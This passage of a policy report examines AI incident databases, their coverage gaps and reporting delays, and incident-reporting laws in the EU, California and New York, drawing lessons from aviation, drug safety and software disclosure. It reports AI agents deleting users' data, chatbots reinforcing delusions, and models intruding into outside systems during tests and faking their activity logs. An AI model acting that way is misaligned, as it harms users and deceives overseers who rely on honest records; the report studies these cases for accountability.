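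The OECD's process, described in OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, is almost entirely automatic:

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same event.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
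3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common label becomes the label for the event.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three articles by highly ranked outlets.
5. Software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD counts an event as an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these. In late September 2026, the OECD's monitor held about 18,000 incidents and hazards combined, roughly ten times as many entries as AIID.

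AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. It is now a public collection. It includes controversies, so a dispute about an AI product can presumably appear there even if nobody can identify a particular injury. It contains at least 1,060 incidents, the number Xiao and colleagues used in their 2025 study of company responses.

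### Allegations and facts

AIID records publicly documented allegations and doesn't rule on whether they are true. Its editors use "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" for claims in a lawsuit or a single article. They state an event as fact if the company admits it or a court finds that it happened, but keep these qualifiers for anything still in dispute and for claims settled without an admission.

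The OECD's AI-written summaries are less careful. The summary of Jane Doe's lawsuit, *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's Role in Stalking and Harassment*, first attributes her claims to her, but the next sentence states as fact that OpenAI "failed to restrict the user's access" despite repeated warnings. OpenAI had closed the user's account for a day in August 2025 and said it had suspended the account again the day before Doe sued. The summary includes no reply from OpenAI.

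The OECD warns that it does not verify the information in the monitor. It normally generates each entry's summary when it creates the entry, and it adds articles for only four days after the event. A correction that a company issues a week after the event could easily be missing from the entry.

### From users' emails to Incident 1253

Users' reports can take a long time to enter an incident database, and much can be lost before they do, as happened with reports of delusions that ChatGPT encouraged in 2025.

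| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Users send Sam Altman strange emails about ChatGPT's revelations, and a mother complains to the Federal Trade Commission about her son |
| Mid-2025 | Reporters begin covering such cases |
| By July 31 | AIID has an entry, Incident 1106, on chatbots that allegedly reinforced delusions |
| August 4 | OpenAI admits that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion |
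| October 27 | OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis, and *WIRED* reports them |
| By October 31 | AIID adds Incident 1253, on the scale of the problem |

The entries' numbers show by what date AIID had added them, because its editors publish the range of numbers added each quarter.

Incident 1106 appeared within about five months of the first emails and before OpenAI's admission. But the entry depended on journalists, because the emails to Altman and the complaint to the commission were not public when people sent them.

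The later entry, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253*, has October 27 as its incident date, although the harm had begun months earlier. One of the database's public charts measures reporting lag as the time from the incident date to the first article. By that measure, this case had no lag. Under the current rules, editors should prefer the date when harm first occurred, but those rules took effect almost a year after the entry.

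Editors attached OpenAI's October post to Incident 1253 as a "post-incident response". The label is reasonable because the post described changes to ChatGPT, but the post was also the source of the estimates that led to the entry. If OpenAI had kept its figures private, Incident 1253 might not exist, and a rival that never published such figures would have one fewer entry. The entry's four sources don't include the August admission, and readers can learn about the March emails only by opening the attached *New York Times* article.

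AIID used to count only official statements from the organizations responsible for the AI as responses, but Richards and colleagues found that editors rarely followed this rule. Atherton and McGregor now define a response as any concrete action taken because of the incident, including an investigation or a lawsuit by someone else, so an entry labeled "Responded" doesn't imply that the company answered.

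### Reports that never become entries

A private complaint can't normally start an AIID entry because the editors need a public source. Doe's email to OpenAI became usable only when her lawyers described it in a court filing. Users can publish their own accounts, but Atherton and McGregor rank a firsthand social media post below official documents, independent journalism and local or specialized reporting. They accept such a post when it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it. Some of these accounts do become entries. AIID's *ChatGPT users* index lists a single-source entry about a user who alleged that ChatGPT allowed a suicide letter without intervening.

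The one exception to the need for publicity is a "variant", an event that involves the same system as an existing AIID incident and has similar causes and harm. People can report a variant to AIID even if nobody has reported it elsewhere. This helps users whose experience resembles an incident already in the database, but not the first person to notice a flaw.

The threshold for harm excludes much of what users complain about. AIID's rules normally exclude degraded performance, outages and wrong answers that nobody relied on, however many people noticed them. The declines in Claude in 2025 and 2026 would not qualify without evidence of a serious consequence, even though Anthropic confirmed the faults. Husk's "seventeen" clip would not qualify either. Getting a ropeway's hours wrong is no stranger than miscounting the letter E, but AIID has an entry for that mistake because a couple in Japan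 acted on the wrong hours ChatGPT had reportedly given them and were stranded after a hike.

This threshold makes sense for a database of harm, but it leaves out reports that could serve as early warnings. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) wrote in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that they created the category of "issues" because of a backlog of submissions without a qualifying event.

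Among cases that could qualify, the press favors the dramatic ones. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that AIID added between May and July 2026. Eleven concerned chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks, and at least eight of those involved a killing, an attack, a suicide or an attempt at one. These eleven are clearly not a typical sample of what goes wrong in conversations with chatbots. Slow harms, such as a chatbot making millions of people slightly more confident in false beliefs, are harder to record because there may be no event with a date and a victim.

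Language also affects which reports reach the databases. Richards and colleagues found that AIID's sources were almost all in English. The OECD monitor draws more on sources in other languages. Its entry on the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's study lists 15 articles and links to seven in Greek.

The editors' interests also affect which incidents are collected. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated election videos there and searched back through the local press. The search preserved cases that few people abroad would have seen, but it does not show whether Kosovo has more AI incidents than its neighbors. Richards and colleagues similarly suspected that a small team's submissions explained a cluster of entries about ShotSpotter, a system American police use to locate gunfire.

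Nobody knows how many incidents the databases miss, but the study of posts on X gives some idea. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 scheming-related incidents there in five months, while AIID added 217 entries of every kind in the six months from November 2025 to April 2026. The comparison is imperfect because some of the 217 were old, and it exaggerates the gap because many of the 698 caused too little harm to qualify. Still, it suggests that an agent's unsafe action is much more likely to appear in a user's post than in AIID.

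### Where the delay comes from

An incident can enter a database quickly when an institution publishes a notice about it. A self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on November 9, 2026, and the city's notice was in AIID by mid-November.

Editors took longer to add the case of the agent that tried to delete Summer Yue's emails on February 23, 2026. It is Incident 1542, and the lower-numbered Incident 1526 concerns an event on June 4. If editors number cases in the order they add them, they added Yue's at least 101 days after it happened, even though it was one of the most widely shared stories about AI agents that year.

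Other delays come mostly from the wait for news coverage. Incident 1569 concerns Michael Lines, a California man whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly reinforced before a suicide attempt. AIID dates the incident to March 28, 2025, but the lawsuit over it became news only in July 2026. AIID had an entry by the end of that month, so about 15 of the 16 months passed before its editors had a news story to work from.

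Late entries also change the totals for past years. At least 47 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concern events before 2026, including at least 37 from 2025. The AI Index, an annual Stanford University report that uses AIID's data, counted 362 incidents for 2025, according to RockCyber, a security consultancy. If that count goes by the date of the event, the later entries from those three months would have raised it by at least 10 percent.

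### What a count can show

The same AI Index series gives 233 incidents for 2024, so the number rose by 55 percent in a year. It is tempting to conclude that AI became more dangerous, but the number of entries depends on four things:

entries = *U* × *h* × *c* × *e*

Here *U* is the amount of use, *h* is the rate of harm per use, *c* is the share of harms that reach a public source, and *e* is the share of those that editors add to the database. If use grew by 25 percent and press coverage by 24 percent, the count would rise by 55 percent (1.25 × 1.24 = 1.55) and total harm by 25 percent, with no change in the rate of harm per use.

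AIID's recent growth is similarly hard to interpret. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 entries added from August to October 2025, and the next two roundups (Atherton, February 2026; Atherton, May 2026) list 108 and 109. AIID then added 148 from May to July, and its numbering advanced by another 210 by mid-November. The pace has almost doubled in a year, from about 1.1 entries a day to 2. More harm, more coverage or more searching through old articles could each explain the increase. According to the OECD's home page, AI incidents have been getting more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news. The falling share doesn't show that AI became safer, since a boom in business stories about AI would also reduce it.

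Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. The OECD has only one entry for the study of 698 incidents. The software labeled one of the 15 articles in that entry a "hazard" because it found no report of direct harm, though the other articles described deleted files and emails. By contrast, a long lawsuit could produce several entries, since the OECD acknowledges that articles published after the four-day window are likely to become separate events.

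AIID has subtler difficulties with repeated events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some patterns are ambiguous by nature and that uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable. For example, ChatGPT's encouragement of delusions appears in Incidents 1106, 1253 and 1569, and in Incident 1151, about a man hospitalized after ChatGPT endorsed his theory of faster-than-light travel. An editor could defensibly count these as four incidents or as one incident with variants, so OpenAI's total could differ by three for the same events.

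Ranking companies by these counts is particularly misleading, because a company with many users will have more incidents and more reporters looking for them. The counts also ignore severity. Incident 1186, in which shared chatbot conversations became publicly searchable, adds one incident to the count for each of at least five companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI. Adam Raine's death also adds one to OpenAI's. A fair comparison would need the amount of use, the severity of each case and the chance that the press would cover it. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat the counts as safety rates or assume that no entries means no incidents.

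### A record that companies don't control

The best argument for the databases is that companies rarely publish such records themselves. McGregor, who founded AIID, had hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a shared system. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he admits that after eight years they still haven't. He blames legal liability, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use an honest account of how a product hurt someone against the company. Companies do collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, but they keep most of them private.

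AIID can preserve a case that a company would rather not discuss. Microsoft told Zack Korman that it had no plans to disclose the gap in Copilot's audit logs. Korman had to publish his account before AIID could list the gap as Incident 1218, but the record no longer depends on his blog or on Microsoft. Atherton's 2025 roundup describes Microsoft's repair as a "quiet fix".

Editors can also record what a company leaves out. For example, AI Incident Database editors noted that a Facebook statement about a manipulation campaign described the company's immediate response but not how it would prevent a recurrence. Collecting cases in one place lets researchers compare such answers across companies, as Richards, Xiao and Popchanovska and their colleagues have done. These uses don't require a complete count, so gaps in coverage affect them less than they affect rankings or trends.

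### More automation, but little data from companies

The OECD has used language models to select its entries since November 2024 and is reclassifying older ones in the same way. AIID still relies on editors to accept incidents, but others use software to classify them afterward. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that, in a pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human experts at least as well as they agreed with one another on all five classification schemes. It reached that level only after the researchers refined its instructions, apparently using the same sample, so it may do somewhat worse on new cases. Better classification also can't restore facts missing from the original article.

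Shared formats are making it easier to move records between databases. The OECD has published a common framework for reporting incidents, which McGregor credits with starting work on standards at the international bodies ISO and ETSI. The OECD is also developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Direct submissions could help users whose cases never reach the press, if someone checks them. However, common formats, including FLARE-AI's, cannot compel companies to share the complaints they receive.

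At a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University (2026) suggested a mandatory, federally supervised collection of firsthand reports. A bill introduced in Congress in June, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and begin with voluntary reporting.

McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, for which they already have procedures and broader political support. This is probably the easiest way to begin, and it would cover hijacked agents immediately. But until the system expanded, it would exclude reports from users like Allan Brooks, whose chatbot persuaded him that he had broken the world's encryption.

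## What must companies report by law, and how quickly?

Unlike incident database editors, who can only ask companies for information, governments can demand it. Two articles of the European Union's AI Act and a California law, SB 53, already require developers to report certain incidents. New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 1, 2027. These laws all cover events much rarer and more serious than most of what users complain about.

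| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Waiting for the high-risk rules, which start in December 2027 and August 2028 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
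| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest harms | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | AI Office | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
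| Publication | None required | None required | Yearly anonymized summary | Yearly report |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### Europe's two duties

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

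- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so no later than 15 days after it "becomes aware" of the incident, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists shorter deadlines for some incidents in its summary of the Commission's draft guidance, and notes that a first report may be incomplete.

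Article 73 took effect on August 2, 2026, the general starting date given in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, but so far it has had almost nothing to apply to. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, had just postponed the rules for high-risk systems, by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by a year for AI inside regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, will receive some Article 73 reports instead of national authorities.

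Article 55 matters more to users of ChatGPT or Claude, because an ordinary chatbot isn't a high-risk system. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission says that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one of the reasons lawyers give for staying silent.

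The EU's code of practice, which companies may choose to sign, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A signatory must report within 2 days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI has signed the whole code. Meta declined to sign, so only the vaguer wording of Article 55 applies to it.

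### The American laws

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Their developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
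4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same words. New York's deadline is one-fifth as long as California's, but it applies to the same small set of events (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

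California's reports are also secret, and nobody can get them through a public-records request (CalMatters, 2025). The state can show them to legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. The public will get only a yearly summary, with the first due on January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Until then, outsiders can't tell whether any company has filed a report.

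The United States has no equivalent federal law. DW reported that in June 2026 President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their release, but these can't show what users encounter afterward. New York's new office may accept federal rules as an alternative to its own if Congress or a federal agency writes suitable ones, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that discovers its service producing illegal content must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Illegal content includes political speech the government forbids, so this duty serves censorship as well as safety. South Korea's AI Basic Act,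 in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to monitor safety incidents and submit the results of their safety measures to a ministry, but it sets no deadline for reporting a single incident.

### Does a user's report start the clock?

Reporting deadlines in the European and American laws run from when the company knows of an incident, not from when a user complains. To describe that knowledge, European law uses the words "become aware" and California's uses "discover." When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the agreement on New York's law in December 2025, she described a limit of 72 hours after a company determines that an incident has occurred.

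Europe's privacy law suggests how regulators might read "aware". It gives companies 72 hours to report a leak of personal data after becoming aware of it. Under the regulators' guidelines, a company that hears about a possible leak from a member of the public may first investigate for a short time, and it counts as aware once it is reasonably certain that the leak happened. If the AI Office took the same view, a company could briefly investigate a user's report, and the deadline would run from when the company was reasonably certain that an incident had happened.

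The choice matters to people like Jane Doe, who warned OpenAI about her ex-boyfriend on November 13, 2025. None of these laws clearly covered her report, but suppose one had, with a 15-day limit. If the law counted OpenAI as aware once it received her email, the deadline would have been November 28. If the law counted OpenAI as aware only after it confirmed what she wrote, and nobody looked into it, the 15 days would never have started.

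A rule of the second kind rewards slow triage, because a company has no deadline to meet while a complaint sits unread. The code of practice partly addresses this with a provision under which signatories should consider looking for incidents in news reports, social media posts and incident databases, and making it easier for users to report incidents to them. This doesn't commit signatories to either step, but one that ignored a widely shared report would have trouble explaining why it was unaware of the incident.

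Users can also report incidents directly to the state. SB 53 requires California's emergency office to accept reports from "a member of the public" as well as from developers, and IRMI, an insurance publisher, quotes the same provision from New York's law. According to the text at CounselStack, a report includes the date, a plain description, whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident.

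That last item is nearly impossible for an ordinary user to provide. A person who sees a chatbot lie can describe the lie, but can't show that the model was evading its developer's monitoring or that the risk of catastrophe has risen, because the evidence is in the company's logs. The provision is more useful to a company that finds another company's agent in its systems, or to a researcher who has collected records. Public reports go to the state, so the developer's 15 days would presumably begin only when it heard about the incident from the state or found it independently, and the law doesn't require anyone to reply to the person who made the report.

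China's measures come closer to that by requiring companies to provide a convenient way to complain, publish how long a response will take, and tell people the result. A company that never replied would be breaking the rules, though they don't guarantee a useful answer.

### Three reports and the laws they would trigger

The limits of these laws are easiest to see with behavior that users have actually reported.

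| Reported behavior | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update makes a chatbot flatter its users | No | Only if it leads to serious harm to health | No |
| An agent deletes a customer's data | Only in a high-risk system | Only if the harm to property is serious | No, unless the damage is catastrophic |
| A chatbot contributes to a death | Not for an ordinary chatbot | Probably, within 10 days | Only if "loss of control" caused the death |

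OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 came before Article 55 took effect that August. If a company released a similar update today, it would not have to report the excessive praise alone. If it learned that the update had worsened someone's psychosis, that would count as serious harm to health, and the company would have 15 days to report it under the code. But it might withdraw the update long before it learned of any such case.

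The deletion of Jason Lemkin's database on Replit would probably not be a reportable incident in any jurisdiction. He recovered the data, and even a permanent loss would qualify only if it counted as serious harm to property, a phrase written with physical damage in mind. Article 55 also places the reporting duty on the model's provider, while customers complain to the company that built the agent. If those are different companies, the model provider may never learn of the incident.

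A death is the clearest case. The EU's definition includes incidents that lead "indirectly" to a death, which could cover a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, but the company could argue that the person was already ill or that the chatbot had urged them to seek help. Article 55 also doesn't state whether deaths outside Europe count, and most of the known cases are American.

In California, whether a death counts as a critical safety incident when a chatbot encouraged the suicide depends on whether the chatbot was out of its developer's control. Most people would probably say that the product worked badly but remained under the company's control, which would mean the death doesn't count. Another California law, SB 243, as enacted in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell the state each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services.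 Those reports wouldn't give officials details of any particular death.

### Intrusions during security tests

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside organizations' systems during security tests. No chatbot user reported these incidents, but the incidents are the best test of the reporting laws so far, because they affected real organizations and the developers had detailed logs.

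In the most serious case, the victim noticed the intrusion first. Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, detected it and stopped it without outside help, according to KQED. The company told the police and published a notice on July 16 without knowing whose AI agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent had been running on its models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

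Five days is quick if the count starts with Hugging Face's notice, but it may be slow if it starts with OpenAI's first warning. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. OpenAI then let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only the period from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had handled the incident. The most independent account therefore doesn't establish when OpenAI knew enough to report, and every legal deadline depends on that date.

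In California's view, OpenAI published its account voluntarily. On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had tentatively reached the same view in July. Nobody was hurt, which rules out three of the law's four categories of incident. On the fourth, they were unsure whether the models had deceived OpenAI and thought it even less likely that the incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

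The evidence of deception became stronger after Snow spoke, when METR reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk would still be hard to meet, but a state official who had read METR's report might have been less certain. Arnold and Llerena object to the whole arrangement because a company has to know how dangerous an incident was before it must report it, and officials need the report to find that out.

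OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act required the report. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act probably doesn't apply, because it exempts the testing of models before they go on the market.

OpenAI used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and said the unreleased one was mainly responsible. This supports Küsters's position. But GPT-5.6 went on sale in July, so the exemption may not cover everything that model did in the test. OpenAI's filing doesn't resolve the dispute, since a careful company might report an incident even if it had no duty to.

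After OpenAI's announcement gave it a reason to look, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and disclosed on July 30 that three Claude models had also reached outside systems, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The nine days between the two announcements show how quickly Anthropic could search its logs once it tried, but not how long the intrusions had gone unnoticed. Its routine monitoring had evidently not caught them.

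Meta disclosed a similar case in August. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered California's law. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Both disclosures appear to have been voluntary and encouraged by the attention OpenAI's case had already attracted. Without that attention, a company would have had much less reason to disclose a similar incident.

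### Two cases that outsiders found

OpenAI was less forthcoming about other incidents. In spring 2026 its agents took over an abandoned German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks. On September 11, other independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that the company couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

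A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. The Next Web, relying on Reuters, reported that OpenAI had sent the Commission a report but that the Commission wouldn't say when. Euractiv reported on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. Both outlets cite the same Commission warning that reports are "not just a tick-box", so one of them may have misunderstood which incident the spokesperson was discussing.

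The Next Web also explained why a company might think it had nothing to report. The code's deadlines all depend on harm or a security breach, and nobody has shown that the agents on the wiki stole anything or caused measurable harm. A model can therefore act against its developer's intentions for two months and stay outside the rules if it does no damage. A user's frightening conversation with a model also falls outside the rules if it ends without injury.

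### Enforcement so far

Regulators have asked many questions but announced few results. On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests are a significant step because, since August, the Commission has been able to fine companies for supplying incomplete information. Lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

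California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and later subpoenaed the company. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also describes a Federal Trade Commission probe of several developers. These inquiries can compel answers that a short incident report would not contain, but they began only after the incidents were public.

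The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned missing safeguards rather than a late report. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a programming model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework, according to Fortune (2026). No fine for a late or missing incident report has become public under any of these laws.

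Companies may also have had nothing to file. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. A yearly summary with no incidents could mean that companies complied fully, that they didn't comply at all, or that the law requires reports of the wrong events.

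State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI opposed that bill and now wants SB 53 strengthened. The emergency office says the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair concern for a small office, but a short notice takes a company little effort, and officials could ask for details only when a notice looked important.

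Arnold and Llerena propose roughly that. They would require brief reports about unexpected or dangerous behavior even when it causes no harm, allow more time for less urgent reports, and give agencies the power to investigate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, likewise concludes that California must make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena's proposal is mainly about powerful models that companies use internally. It would cover more cases like the German wiki, but a user whose chatbot had encouraged a delusion would still depend on the company to recognize the complaint as a sign of something dangerous.

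## What do other fields show about credible and timely reporting?

Aviation, medicine, software security and road safety all rely on reports from people who notice a danger but can't fix it. Each field has a different way of getting those reports to people who can act on them.

### Aviation: a neutral recipient

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

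The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to an organization that couldn't suspend their licenses, so NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in accounts of mistakes and hazards. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter for details. They then remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the reporter as a receipt. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards.

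If the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule, the receipt protects them from a fine or suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent and they reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or anyone with another violation in the previous five years.

The system has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is good evidence that protection encourages people to report. The evidence that the reports prevent crashes is weaker. Alerts have led to corrected charts, runway markings and procedures, but aircraft and training also improved over the same decades. NASA also warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

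A neutral recipient would help AI users whose complaints never get past a support desk, but it would learn less from each report than NASA learns from a pilot's. A pilot's account of a confusing chart is useful by itself because other crews use the same chart. A user's account of a chatbot's threat leaves out the configuration that produced it, so the recipient would need a right to request the company's records.

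Anonymity would also be harder to protect, because a long conversation about someone's marriage or delusions can identify that person even without a name. Most users have broken no rule and don't need immunity, but it could matter a great deal to employees and to outsiders who test models in ways the terms of service forbid.

### Medicine: reports from the people affected

Britain created the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Doctors, and later other health workers, used it to report suspected drug reactions to the regulator. Patients have been able to report too since 2005. A report needs only an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. Drug companies must also pass on any reports they receive of serious suspected reactions, normally within 15 days, even if they doubt that the drug was responsible.

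Anthony Avery and colleagues evaluated patients' reports of suspected drug reactions in a 2011 study for Britain's Health Technology Assessment program. Patients sent 5,180 of the 26,129 reports over two years, or about a fifth. Similar shares of patients' and professionals' reports were serious, but patients described the reactions in more detail and more often explained how the reactions had affected their lives. Adding patients' reports to professionals' also turned up 47 possible serious reactions that were missing from the drugs' official information. These were leads for investigators, and some may have been false.

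In an earlier case involving psychological harm, viewers sent more than 1,300 emails after a 2002 BBC program about the antidepressant paroxetine. Charles Medawar and Andrew Herxheimer compared the emails with doctors' Yellow Card reports of suspected side effects. They found that users described electric-shock sensations and suicidal feelings more clearly, and often connected them with a change of dose. People who write to a critical television program are not a typical sample, but their descriptions gave researchers specific effects to look for.

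Regulators can find patterns in such reports without knowing how many people take a drug. One method is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that connect the drug with the reaction, and *b* is the number of other reports about that drug. *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. British regulators have looked more closely when the ratio was at least 2, there were at least three reports, and chance was an unlikely explanation.

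The same calculation could be applied to complaints about AI. Suppose that 40 of 2,000 complaints about one chatbot concern encouragement of delusions, compared with 60 of 12,000 about its rivals. The shares are 2 percent and 0.5 percent, so the ratio is 4. The chatbot isn't necessarily four times as dangerous, because news coverage of one company's cases can prompt more people to report them. A month of complaints about the chatbot's login failures would also lower the ratio by raising its total number of complaints, even if the chatbot were no safer.

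Of the four systems, drug side-effect reporting is probably the best fit for AI, because drugs also affect people differently and a single case seldom proves the cause. It also works for psychological harm that only the user can describe. But someone who still believes a chatbot's false claims won't report them, so the form should also be open to relatives and friends. The method also requires complaints about many companies to be collected in one place, and AI companies keep most complaints to themselves.

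### Software: a deadline for publication

Security researchers who report a flaw privately usually set a date after which they may publish it, an arrangement called coordinated disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center normally waits 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days. If a company releases a fix in that time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix.

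Project Zero reported 376 flaws under this deadline from 2019 to 2021, and companies had fixed 93 percent of them by early 2022. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Those figures have no comparison group, but a 2010 study by Ashish Arora and colleagues compared disclosed flaws with undisclosed ones. They found that disclosure raised a company's chance of releasing a repair at any given moment by almost two and a half times.

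Publication can also help attackers. In a separate study of attacks on test computers, Arora and other colleagues found that attacks jumped when a company released a repair for a previously secret flaw. The repair itself gave attackers information. Since 2025, Project Zero has therefore published the company, the product, the date and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, but no technical description.

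AI researchers could use the same arrangement for flaws they can reproduce. It would do less for people like Allan Brooks or Jane Doe, who could have put pressure on OpenAI only by exposing private material. A coordinator could publish a description on their behalf without the transcript. It is also harder to tell when a company has met the deadline, because a change may make a bad answer rarer without eliminating it, so a deadline for publishing a finding makes more sense than one for a complete repair.

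### Automated vehicles: a clock that starts with an allegation

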